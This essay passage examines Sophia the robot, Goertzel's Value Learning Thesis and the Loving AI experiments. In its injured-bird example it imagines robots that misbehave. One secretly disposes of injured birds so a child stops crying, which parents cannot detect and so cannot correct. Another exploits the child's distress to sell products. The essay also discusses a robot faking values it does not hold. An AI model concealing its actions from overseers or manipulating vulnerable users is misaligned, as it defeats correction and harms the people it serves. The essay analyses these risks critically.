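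Hanson gives several reasons for preferring a robot to a phone app for this job. A phone spends much of the day in a pocket or purse, or in use for something else. It cannot walk into the next room or pick up an object to inspect it. It also cannot make people feel they are dealing with a being like themselves, in the same world.

The practical reasons are good if the machine has to take part in household life. A robot could step into a fight between two children that a phone in a coat pocket would miss. The last reason is more about the people, who may explain themselves more fully to something that seems to be a companion. None of this shows that a machine needs a body to learn values. In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt were planning to have human players give moral lessons to characters in a video game. They also saw an advantage in online worlds, where many people could teach the same system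 at once. Goertzel's later preference for robots may be right, but he was writing for a company that sold them.

### The child, the cat and the injured bird

In one of Goertzel's examples, a home robot watches a child react to the family cat dragging an injured bird into the house. The family might ask the robot to help deal with the cat. He writes that the AI behind the robot will learn the practicalities of human values through many such experiences.

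Suppose the child shouts at the cat, bursts into tears and makes the bird a bed in a shoebox. Ten minutes later she is stroking the cat again. A robot could connect her tears with the bird's injury and notice that her anger at the cat passes quickly. After a few similar afternoons, it could predict fairly well what will upset or console her.

Robots with very different aims could make the same prediction. One wants the bird to live, so it fetches a parent. Another wants the child to stop crying, so when it next finds an injured bird, it puts the bird in the bin before she gets home from school. A third is meant to sell things for its manufacturer, so it recommends a bird-care kit while she is still crying. All three have learned what the child values, but only the first has come to value it too. Praise might not correct the second robot, because a parent who finds the child calm has no reason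 to suspect what the robot did.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposes the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. If that is right, a machine can keep getting better at understanding people without coming to want what they want.

Goertzel has an answer, which he calls the Value Learning Thesis. In an essay published by the IEET, a technology think tank, he considers a machine that people teach consistently and thoroughly as its intelligence rises to the human level. If it has little computing power to spare, he argues, it will probably come to hold human values, because holding them is easier than faking them. Liars have to keep track of their lies, and people who live for years in a foreign culture often end up adopting it sincerely. He later set out the thesis in a journal paper,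 *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*.

This is a reasonable argument against a lifelong deception, but the robot that bins the birds has no lies to maintain. It learned a simpler goal that fits nearly everything its family has praised, and a shortage of computing power might make the simpler goal more likely. The thesis also applies only up to human-level intelligence. Beyond that, Goertzel expects a self-improving machine's values to become radically different from today's, much as those of self-improving people would. He says this doesn't worry him, but it might worry a family that had hoped to settle the robot's values during its childhood.

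Goertzel also wants millions of robots to pool their lessons in a shared "mindcloud". That would spread a good lesson quickly, but if the second robot's lesson got into the pool, robots in every household could learn to hide dead birds. He suggests running the pool on a decentralised network so that no government or corporation could easily suppress it or take it over, but this would also make the pool harder for anyone to correct.

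### Minds that respond to upbringing

Yudkowsky had objected to plans of this kind in 2008, before Hanson's talk. He called the mistake the detached lever fallacy, after a science-fiction story in which a captain boards an alien ship that can pass through solid objects, pries off the lever that controls this power and takes it back to his own ship. In reality the lever would do nothing there, because the machinery it controlled is still on the alien ship. In Yudkowsky's analogy, loving parents are the lever, and the machinery is what evolution has built into human children to make them respond to love.

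Yudkowsky added that a response to the environment takes more machinery than a fixed trait. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs a way to sense the cold and start the growth, as well as the ability to grow fur. By the same reasoning, a machine that becomes kind if people treat it kindly should be harder to design than one that is simply kind. Goertzel's own example illustrates the objection, since the cat lives in the same house as the child, with the same affectionate people, and still hunts birds.

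Machine learning has since weakened part of this objection. Yudkowsky pictured programmers writing humanlike emotional reactions into a machine line by line, whereas language models learn a lot of human behaviour from examples. But what they learn still depends on how they are trained. The models in the warmth experiment were trained on kind replies, and they also learned to agree with false beliefs, though nobody intended this.

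Goertzel and Pitt accept that a machine must be suitably built for upbringing to work. The first of their nine recommendations is to build a system capable of several kinds of moral learning. One component would play the part often credited to mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when a person acts and when he sees someone else act. It would focus the system's attention on another person's emotional state. The second recommendation is to match teaching to the learner's stage of development, since a machine that hasn't yet learned to share won't benefit from a lecture on justice. Teachers should live by their own principles, explain why they praise or reproach, and let the machine watch how they treat other people.

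They claim only that these measures improve the odds, and they think nobody can estimate by how much. That is a good reply to anyone who rejects upbringing because it might fail, since a method that sometimes fails can still be worth using alongside others. It is a weaker reply to Yudkowsky, who argued that upbringing may have no effect on a mind without the right machinery. Their design for that machinery was largely untested.

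Their advice on motives also conflicts with Hanson's. They argue that human empathy comes from an infant's physical contact with its parents and from people's ability to synchronize their breathing. A robot of plastic and metal has no such history, so copying human motivation into it might make it behave unpredictably. They recommend that engineers choose explicit, stable goals for the machine in advance and that teachers help it work out what those goals require in daily life.

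## What Sophia showed and how critics received it

Sophia had explicit goals of the kind that Goertzel and Pitt recommended, but they were for getting through a conversation. The robot made its public debut in March 2016. That month Hanson told a meeting at IBM in New York that people need machines "more human than human" in their ethics and wisdom, and that without them "we're doomed". Riccio (2021) reports this remark in *Sophia Robot*. Thomas Riccio, a theatre director, supervised Hanson as a doctoral student, wrote characters for several of his robots and spent about a year as the company's creative director. He admires Hanson but is frank about how far Sophia fell short of the ethics and wisdom Hanson hoped for.

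### Scripts and stumbles

Goertzel, then the company's chief scientist, described three ways of running Sophia. The robot could recite a prepared speech with matching expressions. It could work as a chatbot, choosing from a large set of prewritten replies. Or it could run on OpenCog, his general-intelligence project, which was still mostly research. At first, 90 per cent of Sophia's events were scripted.

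The chatbot used ChatScript, a tool for writing rules that match a person's words to a reply. Sophia sent a visitor's speech to Google's servers, which returned unpunctuated text, and ChatScript searched the text for keywords. It often failed on long sentences. Audrey Brown, one of Sophia's first writers, told Riccio that some people in Britain faked American accents to get better answers.

While the computers searched for a reply, Sophia made stock movements of the head, face and arms to keep up the illusion of thinking. The writers gave the robot a backstory as an eager innocent, "only a few years old", so that audiences would forgive its mistakes. Riccio treats this as ordinary stagecraft. He writes that an audience cannot know what a performer understands or feels, and does not need to. That principle is sound for theatre, but Hanson's safety argument is about the machine's motives, which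 the audience cannot see.

ChatScript supplied displayed empathy, and people had written it in advance. If Sophia said something kind, the kindness was the writer's.

### OpenPsi and the emotion classifier

Sophia's most ambitious software came from the Loving AI project, a collaboration between Hanson Robotics, the OpenCog Foundation and the Institute of Noetic Sciences in California. The robot led people through meditation and talked with them about consciousness. In *Loving AI* (2017), Goertzel, Mossbridge and colleagues wrote that they wanted robots to "express unconditional love toward humans".

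A later version used OpenPsi, a model of motivation that grew out of psychological theories of how people form intentions and regulate their actions. Mossbridge, Mayet and colleagues, in *Emotionally-Sensitive AI-driven Android Interactions Improve Social Welfare*, explain how it works. Hanson and Goertzel were both co-authors. Every goal has an "urge level", a number for how much the goal matters to the system at that moment. Rules take this form:

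Context + Action → Goal Satisfaction

The program uses the context to choose the action that will best satisfy the goals with the strongest urges. In Loving AI, the context was what the participant said and showed, and the action was a line of speech or a facial expression. The goals were often to take part in a particular stretch of the dialogue.

If Sophia's goal was to begin a meditation and a man said he would feel silly closing his eyes, Sophia might follow a rule for reluctant people and reassure him first. With a willing person, it would go straight to the instructions. Its words and expressions came from OpenCog Ghost, a scripting system with a store of prepared phrases, sounds and facial movements.

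OpenPsi is the closest thing to a motive in Sophia's software, but a goal of this kind is satisfied when the conversation moves on, whether or not the man has benefited. The format would allow a goal such as "this person is well", but that brings back the problem of specifying human values. Mossbridge and colleagues called this part of the system "relatively simple rule-based AI".

Sophia's empathic responses relied on a neural network that sorted faces into seven categories (happy, sad, angry, afraid, disgusted, surprised and neutral). The team trained it on 593 recorded expressions and 28,709 labelled pictures. On pictures held back from training, it chose the right category 63.17 per cent of the time, compared with about 14 per cent for random guessing, and it did best with happy faces. It still misread more than one face in three. The result went to Ghost, which made Sophia show the same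 emotion at the same strength about two seconds later.

In the first version of Loving AI, a camera in Sophia's chest tracked the participant's facial features, and the robot copied their movements, including blinks, as well as it could. It did not classify emotions, so it displayed empathy without recognising what the participant felt.

### Eight minutes of silence

In September 2017 the team tried this version on ten people in Hong Kong, who talked with Sophia for 10 to 15 minutes each. Afterwards they reported more loving feelings, especially towards robots, and their hearts beat more slowly. Goertzel and colleagues called the pilot "an exciting success", but wrote that without matched controls its results were "preliminary and inconclusive".

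One participant had written "AI IS FAKE" on his questionnaire and said at the end that he felt disconnected from Sophia. His heart rate still fell, and he too reported more love.

The other participant was in the middle of an exercise when Sophia stopped talking. Eddie Monroe, who led the technical work, noticed from the corridor that nobody had spoken for eight minutes. He looked through the window and saw the man and the robot facing each other with their eyes closed. The night before, the engineers had added a feature that made Sophia mirror a person's blinks. The man later said he had had a transcendent experience, and Monroe suspected that the malfunction might have made it more profound.

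This may have been the most successful session of the pilot. During its best-remembered eight minutes, the robot kept its eyes shut and did almost nothing else, and the rest of the interaction came from the man.

### The two experiments

Mossbridge and colleagues report two larger experiments. In the first, at Hong Kong Polytechnic University in 2017, 26 people each talked with Sophia for 15 minutes. Sixteen spoke English as a second language. Nobody told the participants that the conversation would be about self-transcendence, a state in which people feel less absorbed in themselves and more loving towards others. They filled in questionnaires about love and mood before and after the conversation.

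Feelings of love (p < 0.002) and pleasant mood (p < 0.005) both rose. The p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the sessions made no difference. Changes in heart measurements also suggested less mental effort.

The second experiment, in June 2018, used the emotion classifier and lasted 25 minutes. It had 35 participants. Some talked to the robot, some to an animated version of Sophia's face on a laptop, and some to the same voice coming from a laptop with a black screen. Across all of them, love rose again (p < 0.05), as did "unconditional love", which included love for strangers, animals and objects (p < 0.008). Pleasant mood did not rise significantly this time. The results by condition were:

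| Condition | Love | Unconditional love |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Rose, not significantly | Rose (p < 0.05) |
| Face on a screen | Rose, not significantly | Rose, borderline (p < 0.07) |
| Voice alone | Flat | Hardly rose |

The face on the screen did about as well as the robot, which counts against Hanson's preference for a robot over a phone app. But each condition had only about a dozen people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage for the robot.

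The voice-only condition is the closest thing to a control, because those participants had the same kind of guided conversation without the face. The team used it to argue that the technology caused the effect, rather than participants' wish to give the experimenters a good result. This is some evidence that the face matters, but a change can be statistically significant in one small group and not in another even when the groups don't really differ, and the paper reports no direct comparison.

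Nobody in either experiment talked to a human meditation teacher or sat quietly for the same length of time instead, so the results can't show how much of the change came from Sophia and how much from meditating.

The team measured how closely the robot's or the screen face's expressions matched the participant's during the conversation. Participants tended to be in a more pleasant mood afterwards when their surprise was matched more closely, and in a less pleasant mood when their fear was. The fear result is the most useful one for Hanson's programme. Hanson Robotics' *The Making of Sophia* likewise reports that conversations were more pleasant when the robot failed to copy a fearful expression. The analysis fitted seven emotions to data from roughly two dozen people, so the results may not hold in a larger group.

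A robot that mirrors whatever emotion it detects would not always respond as a caring companion would. When a plane drops suddenly, a frightened passenger looks at the flight attendant's face and hopes not to see the same fear there. A companion who cared about him would stay calm, but the robot would look terrified, and better emotion recognition would make it do so more reliably.

### People's feelings and the machine's values

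Only the humans in these experiments felt love, and Julia Mossbridge, who led the project, did not claim otherwise. Baer (2017) asked her whether it mattered that Sophia could not return people's affection. Mossbridge answered that her lizard seems to love her, and that holding the lizard on her chest feels good even though she assumes that to the lizard she is "a blur that gives her crickets".

That is a reasonable attitude toward a lizard, and perhaps toward a meditation aid. But a questionnaire about how people felt cannot show what a machine would do for them, since people could also report more loving feelings after fifteen minutes with a con artist.

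To test the machine's values, an experiment would have to create a conflict between the person's good and one of the machine's goals. For example, a participant might start crying halfway through a meditation and ask to stop, while finishing the exercise was the goal with the highest urge level. A compassionate robot would stop. The Loving AI papers report no such test. Sophia would have stopped only if someone had anticipated the case and written a rule for it.

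The experiments give modest support to an earlier step in Hanson's plan, which needed people to talk to robots about their inner lives so that the robots could learn from them. Strangers were willing to have these conversations. But Goertzel observed that Sophia could make people feel "seen" even when the AI did not fully understand them. This might help someone relax, but it could also hinder learning, because people might not correct a robot that always seems to understand. The papers also describe no way for Sophia to learn values from these conversations.

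### A citizen that people can buy

Sophia became famous for other things. In October 2017, at an investment conference in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia announced that it had made the robot a citizen, the first country to do so, as Korosec (2017) reported in *Saudi Arabia's Newest Citizen Is a Robot*. The World's *Saudi Arabia has a new citizen* (2017) reported the news alongside the case of a Saudi woman whose four-year-old child has no citizenship because the father is Lebanese. Weeks later, Hanson Robotics was still waiting for formal documents and a discussion of what the honour meant.

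Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher then at the University of Bath, called the announcement "obviously bullshit" in The Verge's *Pretending to give a robot citizenship helps no one* (2017). She described it as "having a supposed equal you can turn on and off" and asked how it would affect people to think they could buy a citizen. Hussein Abbass, a professor who works on making AI trustworthy, objected in The Conversation that granting a robot citizenship meant declaring trust in a technology he considered not yet trustworthy.

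Goertzel defended Saudi Arabia's decision to make Sophia a citizen as a sign that the country wanted to be more progressive, and pointed out that it was also letting women drive. The timing doesn't show that making a robot a citizen helped anybody, or address Bryson's worry about what people would come to think a citizen is.

Although Bryson was talking about Saudi Arabia, her objection also applies to Hanson's hope that robots will join the human family. Calling a household robot a member of the family is a pretence if it does not really care about anyone, but if it does care, and has something like a life of its own, its manufacturer is selling a person. Hanson could reply that today's robots are the first kind and that the law would have to change before the second kind arrived. But his plan depends on people buying better and better robots, so at some point the sales would have to stop.

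### LeCun's puppet and Goertzel's work of art

In December 2017 Business Insider published an interview with Sophia. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, wrote on Twitter in January 2018 that this was to AI "as prestidigitation is to real magic". According to Ghosh, in *Facebook's AI boss described Sophia the robot as 'complete b------t'*, he suggested the names "Potemkin AI" and "Wizard-of-Oz AI" and accused the outlet of being complicit in a scam. He explained himself more fully later that month in a Facebook post quoted by The Daily Dot. He wrote that the comments under Sophia's posts would be good fun if they did not show that many people believed the robot was intelligent. He said it had no feelings or opinions and "zero understanding of what it says".

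Goertzel largely agreed with LeCun on the facts about the software. He told the news site Quartz that Sophia pieces phrases together suitably but "doesn't understand everything she's saying", and that the nearest comparison was Siri, Apple's voice assistant. But he objected to LeCun's suggestion that Facebook's narrow AI was real and Sophia's was not. His objection is fair as a point about the technology, since Sophia combined face tracking, speech and movement in ways that were hard to get working. LeCun's main complaint, however, was about what the public had been led to believe.

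Hanson had contributed to that belief. When Jimmy Fallon asked him on *The Tonight Show* whether Sophia was "basically alive", he answered, "Oh yeah, she is basically alive." The Verge's *Sophia the robot's co-creator says the bot may not be true AI* (2017) called the statement "grossly misleading". Goertzel replied that Hanson was speaking from the heart, as a sculptor who wants to bring his sculptures to life, and said of the company's robots, "Whatever else they are, they are fantastic works of art."

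Hanson made a similar defence. Riccio quoted him in 2018 describing Sophia as "simultaneously real and a work of aspirational fiction", a character that represents what robots might become. *A Neuro-Symbolic Humanlike Arm Controller for Sophia the Robot* (Hanson, Imran and colleagues, 2020) describes Sophia as both a research platform and "a new conceptual art".

Fiction about robots is fine as long as people know it is fiction. But a novelist who tells an interviewer that his story really happened is no longer writing fiction. Goertzel also argued that thinking human-level AI already existed was a smaller mistake than thinking it would never come, because he expected it within five to ten years. He was right that many people underestimated how fast AI would advance. Even so, someone who thinks Sophia understands him may trust its advice today, and a correct forecast about later machines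 would not protect him.

### The deception objection

In 2010 two British research councils brought together experts, including Bryson, and the group wrote five principles for roboticists. One principle is that designers should not make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and that a robot's machine nature should be transparent.

Sophia meets part of this standard. Mossbridge told Baer that Hanson likes to keep hats and headscarves off his robots so that the visible gears in their heads constantly remind people they are dealing with a machine. Leaving the head uncovered was also practical, since Riccio mentions that Sophia could wear a wig only briefly before it risked overheating.

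Visible gears keep people from mistaking Sophia for a human being, but they don't show who wrote the robot's lines or whether it understands them. Even people who worked closely with Sophia could be unsure. Giulio Di Sturco, who photographed the robot for National Geographic, found that it began to pose for him after three days. He didn't know whether an engineer had changed the software or Sophia had gone online and done research.

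Most of the people in the Loving AI pilot said they knew that Sophia had no ulterior motives and was not judging them. Sophia had no such motives, but a robot's owner can have them, and Hanson wanted robots to work with children, whose trust is easy to win. A manufacturer that used this trust to sell things would clearly break the British principle, even if the robot's machinery was visible. Goertzel thought telling people the truth would make little difference. He told Ghosh that people who hear that Sophia doesn't understand them still "want to relate to her as a character".

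### Bad publicity and bad arguments

LeCun and Bryson were criticizing Sophia's public performance. Hanson's safety argument had met milder responses, including a qualified welcome from the Foresight Institute and one from a GlobalSpec reader who only wanted a good washing machine. The two kinds of criticism should be considered separately, because even if Sophia is a puppet and its 2017 television appearance was misleading, that would not disprove the claim that safe superintelligence requires compassion.

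Sophia's customers, mostly companies, governments and conferences, wanted a celebrity guest, whereas Hanson's argument had relied partly on customers paying for characters that understood people better and better. According to Riccio, Sophia earned $30,000 to $50,000 for an appearance and $200,000 to $350,000 for a commercial. The writing team had to develop Sophia as a "deeply compassionate" character while also producing scripts for the next event to keep money coming in. Riccio says these jobs often conflicted.

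Hanson Robotics found customers, such as conferences that hired a robot for a day, who paid for a good performance, and a better script was the quickest way to provide one. Families who lived with a robot for years might want something different.

### Research platform and singer

The reply that Sophia is a research platform has some basis. By 2020 the robot had arms and hands with 28 degrees of freedom, and it could draw portraits and deal six baccarat cards in an average of 25 seconds. Hanson and colleagues also described a program for grasping unfamiliar objects, but they had not yet tried it on Sophia's arm. They also wanted the platform to have drives and motives, but these existed only in preliminary form.

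On 29 April 2026, ten years after its debut, Sophia sang three songs with the Hong Kong Baptist University Symphony Orchestra at a concert for the university's seventieth anniversary. The conductor, Johnny Poon, had seen the robot in a newspaper's video and wondered how it would sound with a live orchestra. Ho (2026) reports that Sophia spoke to the audience between songs about how it had helped to write them, and said that one was for a close friend who had been feeling very low.
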